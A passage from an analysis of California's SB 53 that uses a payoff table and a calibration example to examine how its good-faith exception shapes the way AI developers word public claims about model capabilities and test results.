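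Outsiders could also check a developer's record if it has made enough statements. Suppose it has used "cannot rule out" for 20 different capabilities and says the phrase means a chance of about 30 percent. If its doubts are honest and the cases are independent, about six of the capabilities should turn out to be present. The chance that none would be is less than one in a thousand, so finding none would suggest that the developer hedges to protect itself, while finding 15 would suggest that it often knew more than it said. Someone would have to find out what the models could actually do, and the limits of testing would apply to them too.

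### Does the good-faith exception reward precision?

The exception removes one reason to be vague. Suppose again that a model fails all 300 attempts, and that a false statement costs the developer 100 if anyone disproves it. The table compares three statements under a strict rule, which penalizes every false statement, and under the exception. The gains and probabilities are illustrative. The last column assumes that a court finds the numerical estimate reasonable but finds "cannot" unreasonable because 300 attempts can't support it.

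| Statement | Gain from making it | Chance that it proves false | Net gain under a strict rule | Net gain with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot do this." | 10 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| "It succeeds less than 1 percent of the time." | 8 | 5% | 3 | 8 |
| "We found no significant evidence." | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

Under the strict rule, the developer chooses the vague statement. With the exception, it chooses the numerical one, because an honest mistake no longer costs it anything. It would still choose the numerical statement if the court recognized a reasonable estimate only some of the time, as long as that was at least 40 percent.

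The exception does much less to discourage careful wording. "We found no significant evidence" is worth 5 to the developer with or without the exception, even after only 10 attempts, if readers don't ask how many there were. If that phrase impressed readers as much as the numerical estimate did, the developer would gain nothing from being exact. A court could still apply the ban on misleading statements to such a developer if it decided that the phrase implied serious testing, as *Omnicare* would allow for opinions given to investors. Because the exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, a developer that hardly tested might then lose its protection.

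Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagree about whether the penalty discourages developers from talking about catastrophic risk. One argues that developers already have reasons to avoid the subject, and another argues that a penalty can always add to those reasons. The second commenter still thinks the penalty does more good than harm if developers have to say enough about catastrophic risk. That condition seems right. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results, so they can't stay completely silent, but a summary can be very general. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

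Fear of liability can't explain every vague report. "The model failed all 300 attempts" is exact, and if the records are accurate, no later success can make it false. A developer that also describes the tasks, the tools and the state of the safeguards takes little further legal risk, and readers can then work out which success rates remain plausible. Security or trade secrets may justify omitting the details of a task, but seldom the number of attempts. Developers probably omit that number because readers would find it too small, or because nobody has asked for it.
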